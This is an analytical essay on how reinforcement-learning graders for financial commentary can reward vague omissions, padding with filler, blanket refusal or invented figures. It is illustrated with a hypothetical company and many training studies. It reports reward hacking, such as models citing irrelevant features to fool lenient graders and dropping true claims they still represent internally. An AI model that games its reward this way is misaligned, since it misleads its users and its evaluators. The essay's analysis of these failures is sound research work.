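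Suppose the rubric has ten equal criteria, one about organic growth and one about debt, and the judge gives credit for a stated figure without checking it. If the judge gives no credit for vague sentences on these two criteria, the vague commentary's score falls by 0.2 and the precise commentary wins. If the judge gives them half credit, for example by counting "a disciplined approach to its balance sheet" as half an answer about debt, the score falls by only 0.1 and the vague commentary wins.

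The stated weights can also be a poor guide to each score's influence, because only differences within a GRPO group count. If the judge scores every report between 0.80 and 0.85 while the numeric scores run from 0.6 to 1.0, the numeric check largely determines the ranking, even with half the weight.

For a single figure, the judge's credit for a vague phrase works like a guaranteed reward for not answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trains with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward, *a*, for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. At *a* = 0.3 the threshold is 0.65, which is exactly the policy's chance of getting organic growth right. If the judge gave a vague phrase more than 0.3, the policy would do better to use the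 phrase than to state the figure.

### How GRPO strengthens the vaguer report

Training can favour omission without any explicit reasoning by the policy about the score. Suppose GRPO samples eight commentaries on Northmere and scores them by plain precision. Six state all five figures and score 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Two state only the three easy figures and score 1.0 each. The group average is 0.85, so each vague commentary has an advantage of +0.90, while the six full commentaries average −0.30. The two full commentaries without errors get the same advantage as the vague ones, so the update favours accurate calculation as well as omission. But a commentary with three figures is fully correct about 84% of the time, and one with five about 27% of the time (if errors are independent), so omission gains more over many groups.

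Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a general account of this process. They asked models whether short programs contained bugs. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and earned *r* if a checker accepted it, which happened with probability *p*. The answer "correct" needed no evidence and always earned *b*. A vague phrase that reliably satisfies a judge is in a similar position. In a group containing both kinds of answer, the expected advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, are:

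unchecked answer: (share of checked answers in the group) × (*b* − *pr*)

checked answer: (share of unchecked answers in the group) × (*pr* − *b*)

Every mixed group therefore pushes the policy towards the unchecked answer when *b* exceeds *pr*. If all eight commentaries state the debt ratio, GRPO has no vague alternative to reinforce, much as it had few or no answers without references to reinforce in Goyal's project. If 1% of a policy's commentaries are vague on some point, about 8% of groups of eight will include at least one vague commentary. If 20% are vague, about 83% of groups will.

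Training can also make the policy more accurate, which raises *p*. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the policy keeps giving the checked answer if accuracy improves before attempts become too rare to learn from. They tested seven set-ups with small models. No run that started with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant items. Just below 1, results varied. One model recovered in all four runs at 0.95, while another recovered in none of three at 0.92. In a control that rewarded answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, accuracy did not improve and all nine runs below 1 collapsed.

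Adding *L* to every reward puts a penalty of *L* for wrong answers in the same terms, so that leaving out a figure earns *L* and stating it correctly earns 1 + *L*. With a penalty of 2, Northmere's organic growth has a ratio of 0.65 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.975, close enough to 1 that the policy might improve soon enough to keep stating it. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the debt ratio, lower than in any run that Bottman and Oblomkov report as surviving from an untrained start. They studied single answers, so the comparison with a whole commentary is loose.

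The code experiment also shows how justified imprecision could turn into evasion. When the training set included correct programs, the model learned to answer "correct" for those, and this carried over to buggy ones. After ten steps, it identified 26% of the buggy programs, compared with 92% for a model trained only on buggy programs. But by step 30, that second model was calling every correct program buggy. Filings that give no way to calculate organic growth could have a similar effect. Rewarding the policy for leaving the figure out in those cases might teach it to leave out Northmere's too, while removing those filings from training might teach it to invent a growth rate for every company.

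Bottman and Oblomkov found that when models collapsed in a related logic task, the models' internal activations still separated true cases from false ones. The models still represented the distinction but no longer expressed it in their output, which is closer to evasion than to lost ability.

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses groups in which only one answer attempts the question. If one commentary in eight states a figure and the others leave it out, its advantage is about +2.65 if the figure is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, so the threshold becomes one half. If a designer set the penalty at 9 so that the policy would state a figure only when at least 90% sure, GRPO would still encourage rare attempts to state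 organic growth whenever they were more than 50% likely to be right.

That encouragement is weak because attempts are rare by then. Che and colleagues prove that a policy can drift towards refusing everything if answering every question loses points on average and its decisions about different questions depend on a shared internal signal. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this, because its effect weakens as answers become rare. In their live tests, it took at most ten training steps for models to stop answering questions they could still solve. Stating all five Northmere figures would lose points on average once the penalty for a wrong figure exceeded 3.9.

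### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this kind of penalty and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed amount that differed between models. They first used logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, a small model answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined to answer 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

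Higher penalties made training less predictable. At a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. A developer who saw only the error rate would have considered both models very safe.

On competition mathematics problems, a larger model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and declined almost none. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25%, and the model still answered 87.6% of the problems correctly, about one percentage point fewer. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and answered only about 63% correctly. Compared with training with no penalty, it lost roughly three correct answers for every error it avoided.

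Giving up that many is rational when an error is penalised ten times as heavily as a correct answer is rewarded, but it would serve most readers of a company commentary poorly. The result at a penalty of 1 suggests that a mild penalty can remove many errors while hiding few correct figures. But these models chose between an answer and an open "I don't know". A model writing financial commentary can write "solid growth" instead, which is harder for a reader to recognise as a refusal.

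### Telling a model about the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried describing the penalty in the prompt, without any training. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically declined fewer than 1% of questions, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. None of them declined any of the 1,273 medical questions. Very hard science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100 points.

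*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models' stated confidence was often useful, but they did not act on it. On a very difficult exam with high penalties, GPT-5-nano's average score was −0.69. When the researchers themselves applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence, the score rose to almost zero, which a model would get by never answering.

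The wording of the prompt can matter more than the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Telling a small model to leave out doubtful figures could therefore make it much vaguer without making it better at choosing which figures to omit.

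Larger models respond somewhat better. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered. Current models also differ widely in how readily they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a correct one. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, while Claude Fable 5.1's published scores imply about 69%. If the starting model often declines, GRPO has more abstentions to reinforce.

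### When guessing pays instead

The usual way of grading models also rewards the habit of always answering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a correct answer earns 1 and both errors and "I don't know" earn 0, declining is never the best choice, because even a very unlikely guess has a positive expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. They compare a model graded this way to a student who is unsure of a date on an exam and writes "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they argue that grading by accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing.

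A numeric check can create the same pressure. If it rewards coverage, stating all five figures has an expected score of 0.796, compared with 0.566 for stating three. The policy should then state a debt ratio even if the value is little more than a guess. Whether training produces vague phrases or invented figures depends largely on how heavily the reward penalizes errors compared with omissions.

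Rewarding exact answers too heavily can also cause errors. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the expected reward for reporting a bug at three times the reward for answering "correct", their two code models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy. In a commentary, the equivalent error would be stating an exact growth rate that the filing does not support.

### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

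Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores, which encourages the teacher to concentrate on the basic skills tested and possibly neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

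For one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who does not mind risk, their formula for the best payment rate reduces to:

payment rate = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both values are 1 and *d* is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best when the unmeasured task is essential, the worker can shift effort freely between tasks, and the worker will do some of both without a bonus.

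The comparison fits a hybrid grader in one important respect, because the numeric check measures whether stated figures are correct, while nobody may be measuring whether the commentary tells an investor what matters. If the judge does not notice missing figures, any positive weight on plain precision rewards leaving out the hard ones, and reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 does not change which commentary scores best. Setting the weight to zero removes that incentive, as a fixed wage would, but also removes the reward for accuracy. The policy would then keep its existing behavior, which in Li and Liu's fine-tuned model included inventing revenue figures.

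The mechanism is different because the teacher neglects creative thinking for lack of time and attention, whereas a policy that omits the debt ratio saves almost no effort and gains because the omission directly improves its measured score. This is closer to the case of a worker who manipulates the measure, which Holmstrom and Milgrom mention but do not make central. Accuracy and usefulness may also support each other in financial writing, since a model that calculates organic growth correctly has better material for explaining the quarter. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula would then favour a stronger reward for accuracy, provided that the policy could not raise its score by omitting figures.

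Their advice on job design may transfer better than the formula. They recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and using rules where performance is hard to measure. For Northmere, one program or model could calculate all five figures and put them in a required table, and a second model could write the explanation. The second model could still describe the debt vaguely, but it could not remove the ratio from the report.

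## Whether models trained for accuracy say less

The Northmere calculations predict that a policy rewarded for precision will leave out the figures it often gets wrong. Experiments that trained models for factual accuracy only partly confirm this. Some models gave shorter answers or refused questions, but others wrote more, often adding true statements that had little to do with the question. How a model wrote before training seems to have mattered about as much as the reward.

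### Meta's reward for factual answers

The most detailed experiment comes from Meta. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason before answering open questions from memory. They scored the answers with VeriScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into checkable claims and searches the web for evidence on each one. The reward was:

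reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

*F* is the number of claims that the evidence supports and *T* is the number of claims in the answer, so the first term is the smoothed precision from the Northmere example. The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of correct claims. For the third term, a language model compares the answer with one from the original model and picks the better one. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

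The judge is there because early experiments produced an answer with high precision and plenty of detail, but almost no information about its subject. In response to "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model trained on financial figures could do the same by calling organic growth "solid" and then listing totals from the balance sheet.

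Chen and colleagues then trained models with different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
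| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for precision alone, its precision rose by 24.7 percentage points and it made more correct claims than before. This looks odd given their warning that such a reward teaches a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty without an error.

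Part of the explanation is that answers had already become less detailed before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own answers, choosing the most precise of ten for each question. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of correct claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Training the model to reason before answering may have contributed, but the fall is consistent with their warning. To guard against the same problem in a comparison method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

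Reinforcement learning then raised the number of correct claims from 17.5 to 30.0. The smoothing in the formula accounts for little of this increase, because at 70% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 raises *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) only from 0.677 to 0.683. An answer with five claims, all correct, would score 0.83, higher than the trained model's typical answer. The policy probably didn't learn to write such short answers because they rarely or never appeared among the four it generated for each question.

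A model that writes long answers can also raise its score by padding them. Suppose an answer contains 23 correct claims and 22 wrong ones, close to the original model's average, and scores 0.50. Dropping ten claims at random would leave the score at about 0.50. Dropping ten wrong ones would raise it to 0.64, but the model would have to know which ones were wrong. Adding ten safe, general facts would raise it to 0.59 without that knowledge.

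The trained model seems to have done some of both. Its unsupported claims fell by more than half, but GPT-4o judged its answers worse. Chen and colleagues attributed this to facts that were less relevant to the question. When they added the reward for detail, precision and detail both rose further, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. They found that the model had inflated both measures with general statements.

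The level of detail therefore does not show whether a model has answered the question. A commentary on Northmere could include more correct figures but drop the debt ratio.

The judge largely solved this problem in Meta's experiment. With a weight of only 0.1, it raised the win rate to 54.4% and left the number of correct claims almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the main model's reward has no separate term for detail. The result is encouraging for hybrid graders, although it rests entirely on automatic scoring.

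### An independent test of five methods

Later work has not fully reproduced these gains. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five training methods, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO. They ran each method in a version of its original set-up, then compared all five using the same base model and tests. None substantially improved on the base model in these common tests, though most of the training runs were smaller than the originals.

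One of the methods, KnowRL, trains a model on short factual questions. A correct answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so refusing scores better when the chance of being right is below two-thirds. This is the same threshold that a penalty of 2 produced in the Northmere example. The reward also includes terms for format and for the accuracy of the reasoning.

Amatya and colleagues trained with this reward both with and without first doing supervised training on example answers. They also tried both the learning settings in the original paper and those in its published code, which have a learning rate ten times higher. The table shows the share of questions the model refused.

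| Supervised training first | Settings | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paper | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No | Paper | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Yes | Published code | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| No | Published code | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model that hardly ever refused had an average reward of about −0.64, so it would have scored far better by refusing everything. Supervised training had probably made refusals too rare for GRPO to sample and reinforce. In another reproduction run, supervised training cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a set of 300 questions. This protection against learning to refuse disappeared at the higher learning rate. The stable run lasted only 150 steps, so the protection may also wear off in longer training.

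The finished model that KnowRL's developers published does decline many questions, which makes it look more accurate. On 500 difficult questions, its measured accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published gain. But this measure leaves out the questions the model declines, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of the total. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two. A financial developer who tracked only the share of stated figures that were correct would have recorded this as a near tripling of accuracy.

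A method called FAITH produced the shortest answers, cutting the average biography from 274 words to three. Its precision on biographies was the highest, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but it made an average of 0.4 correct claims instead of 12.0. The short answers seem to come from the choice of training examples rather than the reward, because answers were already three words long after supervised training on short answers to quiz questions, and reinforcement learning left them at that length.

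In the reproduction of Meta's method, precision rose slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests. The number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general requests. The run had about a tenth as many training steps as the original and updated only a small set of added weights, so it does not refute Meta's result.

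In Meta's short run, supervised training alone cut the number of correct claims per biography to 10.3, and reinforcement learning barely changed that number. In Meta's full run, the supervised stage also reduced detail, and only the later training restored it. Developers who stopped before that later training could end up with a terser model.

Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler claims, which are true but do not address the prompt. They found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and biographies with more filler received higher rewards. However, across the methods that wrote full-length biographies, the share containing filler ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO was at the low end. The reward creates an incentive to add filler, but this run is not evidence that training taught the model to do so.

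VeriScore is wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Two of the researchers judged 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A model trained with VeriScore would therefore lose points for some true claims, probably the more obscure ones for which a web search finds no support.

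The other two methods allow a rough comparison between rewarding precision alone and rewarding coverage too. FLAME ranks answers to factual requests by precision and trains on the better and worse ones. In the common tests, its model made 10.6 correct claims per biography instead of 12.0, with no gain in precision. FactAlign uses a score that combines precision with the number of correct claims. Its published model made 32.4 correct claims per answer, up from 30.5 for the model it started from, and 12.0 unsupported claims, down from 14.7. But when Amatya and colleagues used FactAlign to train a smaller model on part of the data, its combined score fell. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that counting correct claims protects detail.

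### A pass-or-fail reward that kept the correct claims

A reward that looks much more likely to cause vagueness did not cause it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. A larger model compared each answer with web documents and scored it 1 if nothing in it contradicted them and 0 otherwise, with no credit for detail.

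A vague answer easily passes this test, and any figure that might be wrong lowers the expected reward. The Northmere policy would therefore maximize its expected reward by stating no figures.

Yet the larger of the two models became selective instead of vague. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were wrong. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9. When the researchers instead trained the same model on the share of claims that VeriScore found correct, its score fell to 42.2. That agrees with Meta's finding that judges liked the answers less after training on precision alone.

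Part of the difference comes from the strength of the penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set it at 0.001 in a comparison run, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Raising it to 0.003 prevented this. Their main 8-billion-parameter model kept its answers detailed at 0.001, so the comparison probably used the smaller model, and the penalty needed seems to vary between models.

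They also stopped training if a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval. A model that became very vague would probably have failed that test, so stopping early may partly explain the published results. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model trained with VeriScore lost 23% on AlpacaEval, presumably under the same rule.

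Unlike VeriScore, the reward itself gives the model no incentive to leave out true claims that the documents do not mention, because the checker flags only contradictions. It also doesn't encourage the model to add safe facts, because they cannot turn a failing answer into a passing one. Pass-or-fail scoring seems to help prevent such padding. When the researchers instead rewarded the percentage of claims that did not contradict the evidence, the model raised its score by making true but less relevant statements.

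In addition, about 70% of the claims in the original model's biographies were incorrect, so cutting doubtful ones removed very little of value. The model also appears to have been able to distinguish doubtful claims to some extent. On short questions about less famous subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it did as well as before training, so training had not removed the knowledge.

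If a financial model gets organic growth right 65% of the time and cannot distinguish its correct calculations from its incorrect ones, omitting the figure loses a correct number in about two out of three commentaries. The same reward could therefore do far more damage to a fairly accurate financial model than it did to a model that wrote biographies and was usually wrong.

Counts of correct claims also miss some kinds of vagueness. "She was born in 1952" and "she was born in the 1950s" each count as one correct claim, so a model could make every date less precise without changing the total. In the example answers that Chen, Asai and colleagues compare, the model trained with VeriScore wrote more high-level, trivially true statements, while the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward kept more detail. This comes close to evasion by vagueness, but there are too few examples to tell how common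 it was.

### What happens when the checks miss the task

Answers can shrink much further when a reward checks only surface features. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) studies instruction following rather than factual accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, an existing set of tasks in which a program checks requirements such as particular words or formats.

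After 180 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer on held-out prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Some answers in training contained little besides the required words. Later ones contained empty headings or repeated the same phrase many times.

Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model on their own tasks, which add requirements about what each part of the document must cover. A language model judges these requirements, which account for most of the reward. The answers did not collapse, even when the researchers used short prompts laid out like those in IFTrain but on different topics. On two outside tests of instruction following, the model trained on IFTrain did slightly worse than the original, and the model trained on the researchers' own tasks did slightly better.

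The comparison suggests that a numeric check should not be the only test of a commentary. If a rubric requires an explanation of Northmere's debt, the policy cannot satisfy it with three correct totals. But Goldstein and colleagues' requirements are quite specific about content, and a criterion such as "discusses the balance sheet" would be much easier to satisfy with an empty sentence.

A reward can also have the opposite fault. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, V, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and a program could calculate exactly which ones had determined the decision. The researchers trained the model separately with seven kinds of flawed grader while tracking its true score.

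One grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite almost everything. In two runs, the average number of cited features rose to 7.5 and 8.6, and one late explanation cited eight features where three would have been enough. In the first of these runs, the final model scored 0.940 on test cases under the flawed grader, while the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A grader that checked only whether the relevant features were present had a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which training on a rubric alone raises the score while answers become less precise and concise.

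With an exact grader, which penalised both missing and irrelevant features, the model ended up citing about four features and its true score rose to 0.871, so saying less was an improvement in this case. The first flawed grader did worse than the exact one in all ten further runs with other set-ups, but by much smaller amounts. In three of those runs, the difference was within the noise.

V and colleagues' results support only half of the prediction for financial writing: that rewarding coverage without penalizing irrelevant material encourages padding. They did not test a grader that rewarded precision alone, which is the design most likely to cause omission.

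### What financial training has measured

No published study appears to have counted the exact figures in a financial model's reports before and after training on a hybrid grader. The available projects either used a different kind of reward or measured something else.

AgentScope's *How to Train a Finance Deep Research Agent* gives the most relevant results. It describes an agent that looks up financial data and writes research reports. The developers trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 questions without reference answers. The main part of the reward was "analytical sufficiency", which measures whether a report organises evidence and reasons from it. Other parts covered factual accuracy, traceable citations and presentation. A language model extracted the relevant material from each report, and fixed rules calculated the scores from that material.

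The overall reward rose from about 0.54 to 0.75 during training. Analytical sufficiency improved most, from about 0.30 to over 0.60, while the score for auditing sources rose from about 0.60 to 0.73. In a case study, citations increased from about 10 to about 21.

A reward based mainly on the quality of the analysis did not make this agent cite less evidence, at least in the published example. Citations also rose in the Stanford citation project, though by much less. But a citation can support a sentence that contains no figures, and 21 citations to headline totals would be less informative to an investor than ten that covered the difficult ratios.

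Financial data services limit how often a program can use them and sometimes fail to respond. Models that encountered these problems in training began to avoid the tools and invent data. AgentScope warns that optimising for analytical sufficiency alone encourages the same shortcut. A model that could not reach the accounts could have written a vague sentence or said that the figure was unavailable, but neither would have given the grader much evidence to reward.

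Its developers responded by storing the results of earlier searches, repeating failed requests and penalising reports written with almost no tool use. The same precautions would matter for a hybrid grader that penalises missing figures. If a data service fails and the policy leaves out Northmere's debt ratio because it couldn't retrieve it, the report has the same gap as it would after deliberate evasion. Penalising both equally could teach the policy to make up a ratio.

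The other financial projects provide less evidence about omission. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* uses ten yes-or-no quality criteria and gives no credit to advice that would seriously harm the business, but its reward does not check numbers. Xiao and colleagues trained on only 172 examples, and the gain of 0.4 points was probably too small to show much about how training changes the writing. *Trading-R1* (2025) rewards investment arguments that support each opinion with a quotation and a source, because earlier versions of the model had strayed from their input data. This should discourage unsupported opinions, but the quotation does not have to contain a figure.

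Outside finance, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains a model to write weather reports, using a reward that is closer to a hybrid grader. The reward combines a rubric score with a measure of how well the report's claims match those in a reference report. The measure compares them in both directions, so leaving out a claim lowers the score, as does adding a false one. The model also receives a fixed penalty unless it has successfully used its tools to examine the weather data. However, language models do all the judging, so a vague statement about rainfall might still count as a match.

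*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment on numbers themselves. It trains a small model to answer questions from a set of documents, concentrating on numerical claims. The same model writes an answer, turns the claims in that answer into questions, and then answers those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. The reward is 0 if all the new answers match the original claims and −1 if any differ.

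This rule does not reward a model for stating a figure correctly. Taken literally, the formula gives a commentary with no figures a reward of 0, the best possible score, because there is nothing to mismatch. Li and colleagues report that training substantially reduced hallucination on several benchmarks. That reduction could have come from more careful reading or from stating fewer figures.

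## Ranges, rounding and hedged wording in place of exact figures

A model can mention a figure without giving its exact value, by rounding it, giving a range or describing its size in words. How much the reader loses depends on whether the figure is reported or forecast.

Northmere's organic growth for the third quarter is a reported figure. The filing gives it as 3.1%, so a writer who puts "2% to 5%" gives the reader less information than the filing does. Next year's organic growth is a forecast, so "2% to 5%" may be the most accurate thing an analyst can write, and an analyst who wrote "3.1%" would be claiming knowledge they don't have. Company guidance is also a reported figure, though it often comes as a range. If Northmere's managers tell investors to expect growth of 2% to 5%, a commentary that gives only the midpoint misstates the guidance.

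The policy gets organic growth right only 65% of the time, so a range around a reported figure could still honestly reflect how reliable the policy is. But a range would often not help, because most of the wrong answers Nandula analysed had the wrong scale, period or column, and a narrow range around such a number would still miss the true value.

### From an exact figure to silence

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, offer a way to measure how much each form of words gives up. They value a correct answer by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

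value = log(initial width ÷ remaining width) ÷ log(initial width ÷ finest width)

A wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is, and giving no answer scores 0. For dates, the scoring starts from a window of 1,000 years, so a correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36.

The same formula applies to Northmere. Suppose that before opening the filing, a reader thinks organic growth could be anywhere from −20% to 30%. Suppose also that precision finer than 0.1 percentage points isn't useful.

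| Form | Wording | Remaining width | Value if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | "3.1%" | 0.1 points | 1.00 |
| Rounded figure | "about 3%" | 1 point | 0.63 |
| Range | "2% to 5%" | 3 points | 0.45 |
| Verbal magnitude with a clear meaning | "single-digit growth" | 10 points | 0.26 |
| Verbal magnitude without one | "solid growth" | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |
| Silence | | 50 points | 0 |

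Because of the logarithm, every tenfold loss of precision carries the same penalty of 0.37. That is probably too harsh on rounding, since few investors care about the difference between 3.1% and 3%. It can also be too lenient. If Northmere's lenders set a limit of 2.45 times earnings, rounding its debt ratio from 2.4 to 2.5 would make the company appear to breach the limit when it had complied.

With this scoring rule, a range can be a reasonable choice for an uncertain model. Stating organic growth exactly has an expected value of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If "2% to 5%" has a 90% chance of being right, its expected value is 0.31.

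Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose how detailed their answers should be. They asked each model the same question 20 times and found the most specific answer that at least 16 replies supported. If the replies disagreed about the day of Einstein's birth but all implied 1879, the target answer was "1879". If the replies had nothing in common, it was "I don't know". After fine-tuning on these targets, accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, and the average value of the answers also rose.

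The models' accuracy would have risen even if they had become vaguer about everything. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared them with a baseline in which the untrained models' answers were all coarsened to one fixed level, chosen in hindsight to give the best score. The three smaller models beat this baseline in several tests. On other kinds of question, all four models became coarser more often where the original model had been less confident. This is good evidence that a model can learn to be imprecise when imprecision is justified, at least by imitating suitable examples. It does not show what a model would learn from a reward that it could raise by being vague.

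### Hedges that leave the claim unchanged

"Organic growth was probably 3.1%" is as specific as "organic growth was 3.1%". The reader learns from the hedge that something may be wrong, but not what. Ellinger and Groh give the example of "probably March 10, 1879", which could express doubt about the day, the month or the year.

Hedged wording also leaves the strength of the doubt unclear. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, note that "likely" and "I guess" don't correspond to any particular probability. Even "I think there is an 80% chance" could mean that the model feels 80% sure, which is different from being right 80% of the time. They prefer less precise claims to hedged ones, and they rank claims by how many possibilities each rules out. An exact claim rules out most possibilities, a vaguer one rules out fewer, and silence rules out none.

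Jiang and colleagues' method samples many answers from a model, groups them by meaning and writes a broader claim that covers several groups. A 7-billion-parameter model using it was more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. However, their measure of accuracy gave full credit to any true answer, no matter how broad, so the small model could score higher by making less specific claims.

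A simple numeric check usually ignores hedges, as it did with the "about" in Calder's "about $5 billion", so it gives a model no reason to add them.

### Scoring a range

The simplest way to score a range is to check whether it contains the true value. The hit rate is the share of ranges that do. (Statisticians call this coverage, which is different from the share of required figures that a commentary states.) A policy rewarded only for hits should learn to make every range as wide as it can. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that a model that always answered "between minus infinity and plus infinity" would have a perfect hit rate.

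Ordinary statistical methods can also produce ranges that are correct but too wide to be useful. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) compares several ways of putting a range around an estimate. One method, designed to hold in the worst case, produced ranges that always contained the true value but were so wide that it scored above 10 on a measure where lower is better. The best valid method scored 0.276.

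That measure is the Winkler interval score, which adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2 ÷ *α*) × (distance by which the true value falls outside the range)

*L* and *U* are the lower and upper ends of the range, and *α* is the share of ranges that should miss the true value. For 80% ranges, *α* is 0.2, so each percentage point outside the range adds a penalty of 10. Suppose the true growth rate is 6.2%.

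| Statement | Width | Distance outside | Penalty | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6% to 6.5%" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "5% to 8%" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "6.5%" | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| "7% to 7.5%" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| "0% to 20%" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

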